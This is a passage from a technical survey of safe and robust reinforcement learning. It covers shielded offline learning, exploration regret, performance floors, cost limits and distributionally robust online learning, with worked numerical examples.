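All these methods guarantee at most that the new policy is not much worse than the reference. If the reference is dangerous, SPIBB copies its dangerous actions wherever data are scarce. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) adds a shield that blocks such actions. The shield requires knowing which states are unsafe, which are targets, and which transitions are possible.

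The method first computes a confidence interval for the probability of every possible transition. It then finds, for each action, the worst-case probability of reaching a target before any unsafe state if the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. With a risk limit of 0.2, a shield blocks the action unless this probability exceeds 0.8. The planner removes blocked actions from the reference policy, spreads their probability equally over the remaining actions, and runs SPIBB with this shielded policy as the reference. With 90 per cent confidence, every action the shield allows also meets the limit in the true environment, provided that the shield allows at least one action in each state.

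Galesloot and colleagues ran each method 1,000 times on four problems, with SPIBB thresholds of 3 or 7. The shielded versions generally did better than the unshielded ones with small datasets, especially in the worst 1 per cent of runs, and about equally well with large datasets. On the largest problem, a Pacman maze with 118,000 states, the worst 1 per cent of shielded runs scored higher than the average unshielded run at every dataset size.

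Part of this advantage comes from the map of possible transitions and the list of unsafe states, which plain SPIBB does not use. With little data, the shield relies mostly on these because its intervals for the transition probabilities are still wide. On a frozen lake with 64 cells, four actions and three possible next cells for each action, narrowing every interval to within 0.1 of its centre takes about 480 visits per state-action pair. After three visits, the interval still runs from almost 0 to 1.

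The risk limit applies to each decision separately and doesn't count risks the agent has already taken, which Galesloot and colleagues accept to keep the computation tractable. Suppose one action is certain to reach the target, while another earns a higher reward but causes an accident with probability 0.1 and otherwise returns the agent to the same state. The shield allows the risky action because an agent that takes it once and then takes the safe action reaches the target with probability 0.9. The shield also allows a policy that takes the risky action every time, although this policy causes an accident within ten attempts with probability 0.65 and is certain to cause one eventually. An operator who needs to limit total risk must therefore check the finished policy's worst-case probability of an accident.

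## Mixing while learning: uniform exploration and performance floors

SPIBB and its successors learn from previously recorded data. An online agent collects its own data, so each policy it plays affects both its current return and what it will know later. Regret in this section is plain regret in one fixed but unknown transition model, summed over $K$ episodes of $H$ steps with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent can mix in random actions to learn about all its available actions, or a trusted reference policy to limit its losses while learning.

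### The cost of random actions

The most common exploration method, ε-greedy, takes a uniformly random action with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value. This is per-step mixing with the uniform policy, where $\lambda=1-\varepsilon$.

Suppose the agent has already found the best policy but keeps exploring. A random action at step $h$ can forfeit at most the rewards of that step and all later ones, which add up to $H-h+1$. Each step is random with probability $\varepsilon$, so the expected loss per episode is at most

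$$\varepsilon\sum_{h=1}^{H}(H-h+1)=\frac{\varepsilon H(H+1)}{2}.$$

With $H=20$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the bound is 2.1 out of a possible 20. The loss comes close to it if one wrong action ends all further reward. In that case, with four actions and only one right at each step, the loss is 1.50, partly because a quarter of the random actions are right by luck. If actions affect only the immediate reward, the loss is at most $\varepsilon H=0.2$.

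The loss recurs in every episode, so a constant $\varepsilon$ gives regret that grows linearly, here up to 21,000 over 10,000 episodes. The agent has to explore less as it learns, or $\varepsilon$ has to be set for the expected number of episodes.

### Balancing exploration against estimation error

Assume good coverage, meaning that random actions reach every state-action pair with a probability proportional to $\varepsilon$. After $k$ episodes, the number of observations of each pair is then proportional to $\varepsilon k$, and the error in the estimated returns is proportional to $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon k}$. Summing this error over $K$ episodes gives a multiple of $\sqrt{K/\varepsilon}$. With $a=H(H+1)/2$ and a constant $c$ for the difficulty of estimation, the total regret is at most about

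$$a\,\varepsilon K+c\sqrt{K/\varepsilon}.$$

Regret is lowest at $\varepsilon=(c/2a)^{2/3}K^{-1/3}$, where it equals $3a^{1/3}(c/2)^{2/3}K^{2/3}$. One third of it comes from random actions and two thirds from estimation errors. With a thousand times as many episodes, the agent should explore a tenth as often. Its total regret is then a hundred times larger, so its average regret per episode is a tenth as large.

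*Guarantees for Epsilon-Greedy Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation* (Dann, Mansour and colleagues, 2022) proves the $K^{2/3}$ rate for problems in which actions do not affect the next state. Coverage is easy in these problems because the agent meets the same states whatever it does. In the worst case, the paper's bound grows as $K^{(H+1)/(H+2)}$. At that rate, with $H=20$, a thousand times more episodes would reduce the average regret per episode by only 27 per cent.

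### Where uniform exploration fails

Suppose an agent has four actions and gets a reward only if it takes one particular sequence of ten. A uniformly random policy succeeds with probability $4^{-10}$, about once in a million episodes. An ε-greedy agent can do far worse. If its greedy action is wrong at every step and $\varepsilon=0.1$, it takes each right action with probability 0.025 and completes the sequence with probability about $10^{-16}$.

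If a wrong action ends the episode and the agent can tell how far it has got, it can solve the problem within 31 episodes by trying each untested action in turn, since there are at most three wrong actions at each of ten positions. Random exploration takes so long because it does not target the actions the agent knows least about.

Dann and colleagues measure this difficulty with the myopic exploration gap, which compares the policy that the agent currently believes is best with a better one. Let $c$ be the largest factor by which either policy visits a state-action pair more often than the exploring agent does. The gap is the improvement in return divided by $\sqrt c$, maximized over all better policies. The number of episodes in which the agent still relies on a poor policy grows with the inverse square of the gap, and a lower bound shows that ε-greedy cannot avoid this dependence.

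An agent can reach the best policy through a series of small improvements, so at each stage it only has to find a slightly better policy nearby. In one of the paper's examples, an agent must cross a grid in 13 steps without a detour. If only the goal gives a reward, ε-greedy needs about $A^{13}$ episodes, where $A$ is the number of actions, or 67 million with four moves. With a small reward every $B$ steps, the regret grows as $K^{B/(B+1)}$, which for $B=2$ is again $K^{2/3}$. But if the small rewards lead into the wrong corner, the agent learns to follow them and then needs exponentially many episodes to discover the goal.

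Designers sometimes add rewards that cancel out over an episode, so that every policy keeps its total return. In problems with a finite number of states, these rewards leave the exploration gap unchanged. Dann and colleagues attribute their practical success to their effect on the agent's initial value estimates, which can make untried actions look attractive.

### Optimistic confidence sets

Researchers replaced uniform exploration with more directed methods in adversarial Markov decision processes, where the transition model stays fixed but the rewards can change arbitrarily between episodes. Regret here is the agent's shortfall against the best single policy in hindsight. Papers on this problem usually use losses between 0 and 1 instead of rewards, and the agent observes losses only for the actions it takes.

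The agent can estimate losses without bias by dividing each observed loss by the probability of visiting that state-action pair. If the loss is 0.5 and the visiting probability is 0.01, the estimate is 50 when the agent visits the pair and 0 otherwise, which averages 0.5 but has high variance. The agent also does not know the visiting probability, because it does not know the transition model.

Early work avoided this problem by assuming that every policy reaches every state with probability at least $p$. Li, Zhao and Zhou (2024) report in *Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Mixture MDPs with Bandit Feedback* that a 2019 method achieved regret of order $\sqrt K/p$ under this assumption, and that its regret bound grew as $K^{3/4}$ without it.

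Jin and others removed the assumption in 2020 with upper occupancy bounds. The agent keeps a confidence set of transition models, like the plausible sets of the earlier sections, and computes the highest probability $\bar q_k(s,a)$ with which its policy could visit each pair under any model in the set. It then estimates the loss of a visited pair as

$$\hat\ell_k(s,a)=\frac{\ell_k(s,a)}{\bar q_k(s,a)+\gamma},$$

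and the loss of every other pair as zero. The small constant $\gamma$ (not a discount factor here) keeps the estimates below $1/\gamma$, and researchers call its effect implicit exploration.

Both changes to the denominator lower the estimated loss, especially for rarely visited pairs. Suppose the true loss is 0.5 and $\gamma=0.01$. A pair with visiting probability 0.5 and upper bound 0.52 has an average estimate of 0.47. A pair with visiting probability 0.01 and upper bound 0.03 has an average estimate of 0.125, so it looks much better than it is and the agent visits it more often. Much of this distortion disappears as data accumulate and the upper bound approaches the true probability.

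A robust planner uses the same kind of set to avoid actions whose outcomes are uncertain, while the optimistic learner assumes a favourable model and tries those actions. If that model is wrong, the learner loses some return but gets data that correct the error.

*Policy Optimization in Adversarial MDPs* (Luo, Wei and Lee, 2021) extended optimism to methods that update the policy separately in each state. It subtracts an explicit bonus from the loss of rarely visited states. Suppose the estimation error in a state is 0.01 divided by the probability that the agent visits it, so a state visited with probability 0.001 has an error of 10. If the best policy always visits this state, the error can add 10 to the regret bound in every episode. With the bonus, the error is weighted by the agent's visiting probability instead of the best policy's, so it adds $0.001\times10=0.01$.

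The bonuses create errors of their own, so Luo and colleagues increase the weight of later bonuses by a factor of $1+1/H$ per step. Each step's bonus can then cover the errors at the next step, and the total increase stays below a factor of three because $(1+1/H)^H<3$. This improved the regret of such methods from order $K^{2/3}$ to order $\sqrt K$.

### Exploratory policy covers

An agent can also learn a policy cover, a collection of policies that together reach the different parts of the environment. Some algorithms for fixed losses begin each episode with a policy from the cover and then switch to the learned policy. Luo and colleagues point out that this leads to linear regret when losses change adversarially, because the agent spends part of every episode following a policy chosen for exploration.

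The agent could confine exploration to the first $K_0$ episodes. These add at most $HK_0$ to the regret and leave an error proportional to $1/\sqrt{K_0}$ in each later episode. The best $K_0$ is proportional to $K^{2/3}$, and so is the resulting regret, which is no better than that of ε-greedy with good coverage. However, an initial phase can still reach states that random actions would almost never find.

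Liu, Wei and Zimmert (2023), in *Towards Optimal Regret in Adversarial Linear MDPs with Bandit Feedback*, compare the two approaches for very large state spaces in which known features determine transitions and losses. An earlier method with a separate exploration phase had regret of order $K^{4/5}$, plus a term that becomes arbitrarily large if some features are hard to explore. Liu and colleagues get regret of order $\sqrt K$ by estimating while learning, so the agent spends little effort on policies it seldom plays, but this algorithm takes too much computation to be practical. Their efficient algorithm again starts with an exploration phase and has regret of order $K^{3/4}$.

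### The October 2026 bound

For finite state spaces, Li and Tsuchiya (2026), in *Closing the Horizon Gap in Policy Optimization for Adversarial MDPs*, proved that an algorithm with separate updates in each state has regret of at most a constant times

$$HS\sqrt{AK\log\frac{SAK}{\delta}}+S^3A\log^2\frac{SAK}{\delta}$$

with probability at least $1-9\delta$. Here $S$ counts the states at all steps of an episode. The leading term improves on that of Luo and colleagues by a factor of $H$ and matches the bound of Jin and others, whose method solves a more expensive optimisation problem over all states together in every episode. The best known lower bound is of order $H\sqrt{SAK}$, so a gap of $\sqrt S$ remains.

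After each episode, the algorithm works backwards from the last step. For every state-action pair, it picks the next-state probabilities in the confidence set that give the lowest future loss, so it solves a robust Bellman equation with the best case in place of the worst. It then applies the KL-penalised update from the section on fixed mixing, using the negatives of the estimated future losses as values and the agent's current policy as the reference.

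Li and Tsuchiya also include the penalty in each state's value, which adds an exploration bonus to the estimates. Earlier proofs bounded the error of each state's update separately and so counted the same later losses several times. Including the penalty lets Li and Tsuchiya bound all the errors together, which removes the extra factor of $H$.

The second term of the bound eventually becomes negligible, but this can take a very large number of episodes. With 100 states, 4 actions, 10 steps, $\delta=0.05$ and all hidden constants set to 1, the first term alone falls below the largest possible regret after about 900,000 episodes, while the whole bound does so only after about 350 million.

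### A floor on cumulative return

Optimistic learners can perform very badly at first, which an operator with a working policy may not accept. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, require the learner to keep at least a share $1-\alpha$ of the reference policy's return at all times. In episodic problems, this means that after every episode $k$,

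$$\sum_{j=1}^{k}R(\pi_j,P^*)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,k\,R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P^*).$$

The floor applies to the expected returns of the policies played, not to the rewards received. No learner could guarantee a floor on received rewards, because even the best policy can receive low rewards by chance.

Before each episode, the learner computes an optimistic policy $\tilde\pi_k$ and a lower bound $\underline R$ on its return. It plays this policy only if

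$$\sum_{j<k}\underline R(\pi_j)+\underline R(\tilde\pi_k)\;\ge\;(1-\alpha)\,k\,R(\pi_{\text{ref}},P^*),$$

and otherwise plays the reference, whose return it knows. Suppose the reference returns 10 and $\alpha=0.1$, so the floor is 9 per episode. Each episode with the reference adds 1 to the budget. If the lower bound for the optimistic policy is 0, the learner must play the reference nine times before it can afford one risk, because $9\times10+0=10\times9$. Once the lower bound has risen to 6, three episodes with the reference are enough, and at 9 the learner no longer needs any.

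We can estimate what the floor adds to regret. Let $\Delta_0$ be the gap between the reference's return and the best return, and $\kappa$ the tolerated loss per episode, which is 1 in the example. Suppose the learner has played the reference $m$ times and optimistic policies $n$ times, and that the uncertainty in the optimistic policies' returns adds up to $c\sqrt n$. The upper bounds on those returns are at least the best return, so the lower bounds together fall short of $n$ times the best return by at most $c\sqrt n$. The budget above the floor is therefore at least

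$$m\kappa+n(\kappa+\Delta_0)-c\sqrt n .$$

The sum of the last two terms is at least $-c^2/(4(\kappa+\Delta_0))$. The learner therefore needs the reference for at most about $c^2/(4\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$ episodes, each of which adds $\Delta_0$ to the regret. With $c=100$, $\Delta_0=5$ and $\kappa=1$, 417 episodes add about 2,080 to the regret. Lowering $\kappa$ to 0.1 raises the added regret to about 24,500.

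The added regret does not grow with the number of episodes, while ordinary regret grows as $\sqrt K$, so in the long run the floor accounts for almost none of the total regret. Yang et al. proved in 2022 that the added regret's dependence on $\kappa$ and $\Delta_0$ is unavoidable, with $c^2$ of order $H^3SA$, and gave an algorithm that achieves it up to logarithmic factors. In a similar analysis by Garcelon et al., the number of episodes that use the reference policy grows only logarithmically.

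Problems without separate episodes are harder because, after taking a risk, the learner may be in a state where even the reference policy does badly, so switching back to that policy does not immediately rebuild the budget. In this setting, Garcelon and colleagues' bound on the number of steps spent following the reference grows as the square root of the total number of steps. They also need to assume that every policy eventually reaches every state, and their bound depends on how long the slowest policy takes to do so.

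The experiments used an inventory problem in which the reference policy earned 0.565 per period and the best policy 0.603. Over 100 runs of 70,000 periods, the conservative learner never fell below its performance floor. The same learner without the test fell below it in a substantial share of the first 15,000 periods, especially with a small $\alpha$. The experiments also re-evaluated old policies with new data, which makes the budget more accurate but invalidates the regret proof.

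### A floor in every episode

A cumulative floor permits a disastrous episode if earlier episodes returned enough above the floor. In the example with a floor of 9, the tenth episode could return nothing. An operator whose robot might fall and break needs a floor in each episode, regardless of earlier returns. Li and colleagues meet this requirement with the mixtures described in the section on fixed rates, recomputing the weight before every episode so that the mixture's lower bound stays at the floor.

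Their leading regret term is still of order $\sqrt{H^3SAK}$, as without a floor. The added term now has the factor $1/\kappa^2$ instead of $1/(\kappa(\kappa+\Delta_0))$, plus a smaller one in $S/\kappa$. They describe this as matching the lower bound for cumulative floors up to a constant, but the ratio between the two main factors is $1+\Delta_0/\kappa$, which for $\Delta_0=5$ is 6 at a tolerance of 1 and 51 at a tolerance of 0.1. It is unclear how much of this difference is unavoidable when the floor must hold in every episode.

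If the operator has only records of a safe policy, the learner can first derive a reference policy from them. This takes on the order of $H^5SA/\bar\kappa^2$ recorded episodes, where $\bar\kappa$ is half the margin between the recorded policy's return and the floor. In small random environments with five states and three steps, both mixing methods stayed above the floor and converged to the best policy, while an unconstrained learner fell below it in its early episodes.

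### Mixing under a cost limit

Safety requirements often concern a separate cost, such as energy use or wear, rather than the reward. In *Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024) consider a learner that must keep its expected cost below a limit in every episode and already knows one policy that does so. The rewards may change adversarially, while the costs come from a fixed but unknown distribution.

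The learner first chooses a promising policy on the assumption that costs are as low as the data allow, so it never rules out the best safe policy. It then computes the highest plausible cost $\bar C$ of this policy. If $\bar C$ exceeds the limit, the learner mixes this policy with the safe one per episode. The promising policy's weight follows the earlier formula for a minimum return, with costs in place of returns:

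$$\lambda=\frac{\text{limit}-\text{safe cost}}{\bar C-\text{safe cost}}.$$

With a limit of 10, a safe cost of 4 and $\bar C=13$, this gives $\lambda=6/9$. The mixture's highest plausible cost is then $\tfrac23\times13+\tfrac13\times4=10$. (Stradi and colleagues use $\lambda$ for the weight on the safe policy, which is 3/9.)

As data accumulate, $\bar C$ falls and $\lambda$ rises. The table shows this for a 20-step episode with costs of at most 1 per step, so $\bar C=20$ before the learner has any data.

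| Highest plausible cost | $\lambda$ if the safe cost is 4 | $\lambda$ if the safe cost is 9 | $\lambda$ if the safe cost is 9.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| 16 | 0.50 | 0.14 | 0.02 |
| 13 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| 11 | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| 10 or less | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the promising policy's true cost is 9, reducing $\bar C$ from 13 to 10 requires cutting the uncertainty from 4 to 1, which takes about 16 times as much data. At $\bar C=13$, the mixture's true cost is 7.33, so more than a quarter of the limit goes unused.

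The first row gives the lowest weight the learner uses while it has a promising policy to play. This minimum guarantees some exploration from the first episode, but with a safe cost of 9.9 the learner initially explores in only one episode in a hundred.

The safety margin $\rho$, the limit minus the safe policy's cost, also affects regret in the long run. Suppose the best policy's cost equals the limit and the learner's uncertainty about that cost is $w$. The safe policy then has weight $w/(w+\rho)$, which is close to $w/\rho$ when $w$ is small. If the safe policy returns $\Delta_0$ less than the best policy and $w$ shrinks as $c/\sqrt k$, the regret from playing the safe policy adds up to about $2c\Delta_0\sqrt K/\rho$.

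A cost limit therefore adds more regret than a performance floor, whose added regret stops growing. The best policy's return exceeds the floor by $\kappa+\Delta_0$, so the learner needs only a modest amount of data to show that it is acceptable. But a policy whose cost is exactly at the limit never passes a pessimistic test outright, however much data the learner collects.

Stradi and colleagues prove that the dependence on the margin $\rho$ is unavoidable. They construct two environments such that any learner whose total violation grows more slowly than $\sqrt K$ in one must have regret of at least order $\sqrt K/\rho$ in the other. Their upper bound has a factor of $1/\rho^2$ for margins below 1, so the ratio of the upper bound to the lower bound is ten times larger at a margin of 0.1 than at a margin of 1. A cautious learner may also learn nothing within a realistic number of episodes.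 In the experiments of Li and colleagues, OptPess-LP, an earlier method for cost limits, never left the reference policy, so its regret grew linearly.

### What counts as a hard constraint

Researchers call a constraint soft if low costs in some episodes can offset excessive costs in others, and hard if they cannot. Stradi and colleagues object to soft constraints because avoiding one collision does not undo another. But "hard" covers guarantees of very different strength, even within their paper.

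If the learner knows no safe policy, it cannot both respect the limit in every episode and have regret that grows more slowly than $K$. Bernasconi and others proved this in 2022, even for problems with a single state. Stradi and colleagues therefore give two algorithms with weaker guarantees. The first requires only that some policy meets the limit, and both its regret and its total violation grow as $\sqrt K$. The second requires that some policy meets the limit with a positive margin, and it must first find such a policy. Its total violation stays bounded however long it runs, but the bound grows as $1/\rho^4$, where $\rho$ is now the largest margin that any policy achieves.

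Even with a known safe policy, their limit has the usual weakness of per-episode mixing. In the example with $\lambda=6/9$, two episodes out of three use a policy whose expected cost could be 13. *A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Safe Reinforcement Learning Under Instantaneous Hard Constraints* (2023) uses a much stricter definition, which requires the cost to stay below a known limit at every step. It defines a state as unsafe if every action there has a possible outcome above the limit. Mixing does not help meet this constraint, because even a small probability of a forbidden action is a violation, so the learner has to exclude the action entirely.

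Recent work has extended cost limits that apply in every episode to robots, whose positions and speeds vary continuously. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents an algorithm, SBSRL, that uses no mixing weight. It samples several plausible transition models and looks for a policy that meets a slightly tightened cost limit in all of them. With more data the samples become more alike, so more policies meet the limit in every sampled model. To start safely, the method still needs at least one policy that meets the limit with a margin under every model the operator initially considers possible.

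SBSRL also handles exploration differently from the optimistic methods. ActSafe, a 2025 predecessor, explores first and then pursues reward, and a 2026 method by Wendl and others rewards the agent for visiting uncertain states. In SBSRL, Vignola and colleagues instead require each policy to visit states and actions where model uncertainty is high enough. If the policy with the highest estimated return already does so, the agent follows it.

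The guarantee needs at least one sampled model to be close to the true one. For a failure probability of $\delta$, their formula for a sufficient number of samples is

$$M\ge\frac{\log\delta}{\log(1-e^{-d\,b})},$$

where $d$ is the number of state variables and $b$ grows with the required accuracy and with how far the truth may lie from the initial model. With $b=3$ and $\delta=0.05$, one state variable requires 59 samples and four require about 490,000. Vignola and colleagues report that far fewer are enough in practice, and they tested the method in simulation and on a real robot. Their proof covers Gaussian process models, which give a probability distribution over possible dynamics. For high-dimensional robots they use an ensemble of neural networks instead, which the proof does not cover.

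## Regret when deployment may use the worst dynamics in the set

The learners in the previous section explored the same environment in which their returns counted, but training and deployment environments often differ. A robot may practise in a simulator and then work in a building. *Online Policy Optimization for Robust MDP* (Dong, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a company that trains a policy on its own system for clients who keep the details of theirs private. The natural measure in such cases is the robust online regret from the first section, which compares worst-case returns over $K$ episodes. The plausible set is a ball around the training environment. The learner knows the radius $\rho$ but must learn the centre from training episodes alone.

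### A score that no episode reveals

Ordinary regret is based on the policy's return in the training environment, so the rewards in an episode are an unbiased sample of that return. Robust online regret uses the policy's return under the worst model in the set, which the learner never observes. The learner has to compute this return from estimated transitions, including those in states that the worst model visits often but the training environment visits rarely or never.

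A policy with high returns in training can therefore do badly in deployment. Running the machine at full speed, for instance, is best in model A but worse than choosing speeds at random in model B. Dong and colleagues state more generally that the policy that is optimal in training can have a much lower worst-case return than the uniform policy.

Poor returns during training do not affect this measure, so an operator who cares about them also needs the performance floors from the previous section.

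### The two-state example

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Interactive Data Collection*, prove that learning can be impossible in this setting. Their example has a good state, with a reward of 1 per step, and a bad state, with no reward. Episodes start in the good state and last three steps. In training, both of the agent's actions keep it in the good state. In the bad state at step two, one action leads to the good state with probability $p$ and the other with a smaller probability $q$, but the agent does not know which is which. The adversary may change each next-state distribution by a total variation distance of up to $\rho$, where $\rho\le q$.

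We can compute the worst case backwards. At the last step, the good state is worth 1 and the bad state 0. At step two, the good state is worth $1+(1-\rho)$, because the adversary diverts a share $\rho$ of the probability to the bad state. The bad state is worth $p-\rho$ with the better action and $q-\rho$ with the other. If the agent would take the better action there with probability $x$, its worst-case return from the start is

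$$1+(1-\rho)(2-\rho)+\rho\,\big[x(p-\rho)+(1-x)(q-\rho)\big].$$

A wrong choice in the bad state therefore lowers the worst-case return by $\rho(p-q)$. For $p=0.9$, $q=0.3$ and $\rho=0.2$, the worst-case return is 2.58 with the better action and 2.46 with the other. The training return is 3 in every episode, whatever the agent would do in the bad state.

Training never visits the bad state, so the data are the same whichever action is better. Let $x_k$ be the probability that the policy in episode $k$ would take the first action there. If the first action is better, the expected regret is $\rho(p-q)\sum_k(1-x_k)$. If the second is better, it is $\rho(p-q)\sum_k x_k$. These add up to $\rho(p-q)K$, so in at least one of the two cases the regret is at least

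$$\frac{\rho(p-q)K}{2}.$$

For longer episodes, Lu and colleagues join copies of the example end to end. At the first step of each copy, the bad state also pays 1 and leads to the good state, so every copy starts afresh. An episode of $H$ steps contains $H/3$ copies, and the bound becomes $\rho(p-q)HK/6$. With 30 steps and the numbers above, the learner can lose 0.6 per episode, no matter how many episodes it plays.

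The example is easy for a learner that can start a simulator in any state. Ten trials of one action in the bad state would identify the better action with about 99 per cent probability. Lu and colleagues note that earlier methods could solve such problems efficiently because they had this kind of simulator or recorded data that covered the important states.

### Why mixing cannot supply the missing data

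Uniform mixing makes the agent try every action in the states it visits. But in training, both actions in the good state lead back to it, so random actions never reach the bad state. Exploring with a reference policy doesn't reach it either, because any mixture is itself a policy and no policy reaches the bad state in training.

Lu and colleagues call this problem support shift, because the worst model gives positive probability to transitions that have zero probability in training. The problem remains if those transitions are possible in training but very rare. Suppose the good state leads to the bad one with probability $2^{-H}$ per step, where $H$ is the number of steps in an episode. Every state is then reachable, but with $H = 30$ the agent would see the bad state only once in tens of millions of episodes.

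A reference policy can still help by giving advice. If an experienced engineer knows what to do in the bad state, the learner can copy that action and avoid the loss. But the learner cannot check the advice, and its regret still grows linearly if the advice is wrong.

### When the worst state requires no decision

Lu and colleagues show that learning becomes possible if rewards are never negative and some state has a worst-case return of zero even under the best policy, a condition they call vanishing minimal value. The simplest example is a fail state, which gives no reward and which the agent cannot leave, such as a robot lying on the floor. An adversary limited by total variation does the most harm by moving probability to that state, where the learner has nothing to learn about how to act.

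Adding a fail state to the two-state example makes it learnable. The adversary now chooses the fail state over the bad one because it is more harmful, so not knowing what to do in the bad state no longer lowers the learner's worst-case return. The best worst-case return falls from 2.58 to 2.44.

The condition is weaker than requiring a fail state. Suppose a state gives no reward and leads with probability $\rho$ to a state that does. The adversary can remove exactly that probability, so the first state has a worst-case value of zero even though its training return is positive.

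The proof replaces the total variation ball with a set that contains only next states seen in training. If the lowest next-state value is zero, the worst expected value over the ball equals $1-\rho$ times the worst over all distributions $P'$ that satisfy

$$P'(s')\le\frac{P(s')}{1-\rho}\quad\text{for every next state }s'.$$

The earlier action leads to next states worth 10, 6 and 0 with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. With $\rho=0.2$, no probability may grow by more than a quarter of its original value, so the worst distribution is 0.375, 0.375 and 0.25, with an expected value of 6. Multiplying by 0.8 gives 4.8, the same as moving 0.2 of probability from the best state to the worst.

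Over $h$ steps, the distributions in the new set can make a state up to $(1-\rho)^{-h}$ times more likely than in training. But the rewards after $h$ steps are multiplied by $(1-\rho)^h$, which cancels the increase, so states that are rare in training have little effect on the worst-case return.

The algorithm, OPROVI-TV, estimates the transition probabilities from counts before each episode. It then solves the robust Bellman equation from the last step to the first, adding a bonus for uncertain estimates to get an upper bound on each worst-case value and subtracting it to get a lower bound. The agent follows the policy with the highest upper bound. The lower bound serves only to make the bonus tighter. With $S$ states and $A$ actions, the regret is of order

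$$\sqrt{\min(H,1/\rho)\,H^2SAK},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Finding a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best worst-case return takes on the order of $\min(H,1/\rho)\,H^2SA/\varepsilon^2$ episodes. At $\rho=0$, this matches the best possible rate for ordinary reinforcement learning, where the condition costs nothing because the planner can add an unreachable fail state without changing any policy's return.

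Lu and colleagues apply the method to a warehouse that orders stock under uncertain demand. They treat every backlog beyond a fixed limit as a fail state with the maximum cost for the rest of the horizon. The theory then applies, but the plan becomes more cautious than uncertain demand alone requires, because the ball around the transition probabilities allows a well-stocked warehouse to move directly to the fail state, even if no possible demand in one period could create such a backlog.

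### Why a larger radius can make learning cheaper

Let $D_h$ be the gap between the highest and lowest worst-case values at step $h$. The adversary can always divert a share $\rho$ of the probability to the worst state, so only the remaining share $1-\rho$ carries the next step's gap forward. With rewards of at most 1,

$$D_h\le1+(1-\rho)D_{h+1},\qquad\text{so}\qquad D_1\le\frac{1-(1-\rho)^H}{\rho}\le\min(H,1/\rho).$$

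Over 100 steps, the gap between states can be as large as 100 with $\rho=0$, 63 with $\rho=0.01$ and 10 with $\rho=0.1$. A smaller gap reduces the effect of estimation errors, and the required number of episodes falls in proportion to $\min(H,1/\rho)$.

The same discounting makes the policy more cautious. Suppose an agent can choose between a reward of 0.3 at each of 100 steps and a reward of 0 for the first 20 steps, then 1 at each step after that. After each step, the adversary can send the agent to a fail state with probability $\rho$.

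| Radius | Worst-case return, 0.3 at once | Worst-case return, 1 after waiting | Robust choice | Training return given up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0 | 80.0 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.01 | 19.0 | 45.2 | Wait | 0 |
| 0.1 | 3.0 | 1.2 | Take 0.3 at once | 50 |

To reach the same $\varepsilon$, the learner needs a tenth as many episodes at $\rho=0.1$ as at $\rho=0$, but the policy it learns loses 50 of a possible 80 in the training environment. At $\rho=1$, every model is plausible, so the learner needs no data.

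The saving also depends on measuring the error in absolute terms. An error of 1 is more serious when returns reach only 10 than when they reach 100. If $\varepsilon$ is instead a fixed share $\alpha$ of $\min(H,1/\rho)$, the required number of episodes becomes $H^2SA/(\alpha^2\min(H,1/\rho))$, which is ten times larger at $\rho=0.1$ than at $\rho=0$.

### The supremal visitation ratio

Many problems have no worthless state, and other distance measures do not let the adversary move probability straight to one. He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust Off-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning with Online Interaction*, instead limit how much more often the worst model may visit a state. For a policy $\pi$, let $d_h^\pi(s)$ be the probability of being in state $s$ at step $h$ in training, and $q_h^\pi(s)$ the same probability under the worst model for $\pi$. The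 supremal visitation ratio is

$$C=\sup_{\pi,h,s}\frac{q_h^\pi(s)}{d_h^\pi(s)}.$$

It equals 1 when the plausible set contains only the training environment, and is infinite in the two-state example.

A single state shows how $C$ enters the regret. After $k$ episodes, the agent has visited the state about $dk$ times, so its estimates there have errors proportional to $1/\sqrt{dk}$. Under the worst model, these errors have weight $q$. Summing $q/\sqrt{dk}$ over $K$ episodes gives about $2q\sqrt{K/d}$, which is at most $2\sqrt{qCK}$. He and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{CK}$ for total variation, chi-squared and Kullback–Leibler (KL) sets, so no learner can avoid this dependence in general. They also construct problems with $A$ actions and $C=2^{2A}$. With ten actions, $C$ is about a million and the regret is of order $1{,}024\sqrt K$.

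Their algorithm, ORBIT, also solves the robust Bellman equation with bonuses for rarely tried actions, and does not need $C$ as an input. For total variation, its regret is of order $\sqrt{CS^3AH^4K}$. For KL sets, ORBIT requires a known lower limit $p_{\min}$ on the probability of every transition that can occur in training.

He and colleagues also study an adversary that has no fixed radius but incurs a penalty of $\beta$ per unit of divergence. With a KL penalty, $p_{\min}$ is no longer needed, but the regret bound grows with $\beta e^{H/\beta}$, which is 273 for $H=20$ steps and $\beta=5$.

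In their analysis, a larger radius makes learning harder because the agent can visit rare states more often under the worst model, which raises $C$. Under the condition of Lu et al., the adversary uses its extra power to send the agent to a state where the agent's choices do not matter. He et al. show that with fail states and total variation, the worst model never makes a transition to any state other than the fail state more likely than in training. Learning can then be efficient even if the fail state never occurs in training and $C$ is infinite, so a bounded ratio is sufficient but not necessary.

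They tested ORBIT on small problems. In one with six states, ten actions and three steps, the gap between the learned policy and the best one widened as they raised $C$. In another with five states, the return of a non-robust learner fell sharply as the test environment differed more from the training one, and all robust policies beat it once the perturbation exceeded 0.6. On Frozen Lake, a grid where the agent slips and must avoid holes, the robust policies did better in most test environments.

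### Sets that share the training environment's transitions

Chi-squared and KL sets exclude any next state that has zero probability in training. Ghosh, Atia and Wang (2025), in *Provably Near-Optimal Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning in Online Settings*, argue that this removes the need for fail states or a bounded visitation ratio. Their algorithm, which the paper calls both RVI-$f$ and $f$-ORVIT, again combines counts, optimistic bonuses and the robust Bellman equation. For chi-squared sets, they report regret of order

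$$\sqrt{H^4(1+\rho)SAK},$$

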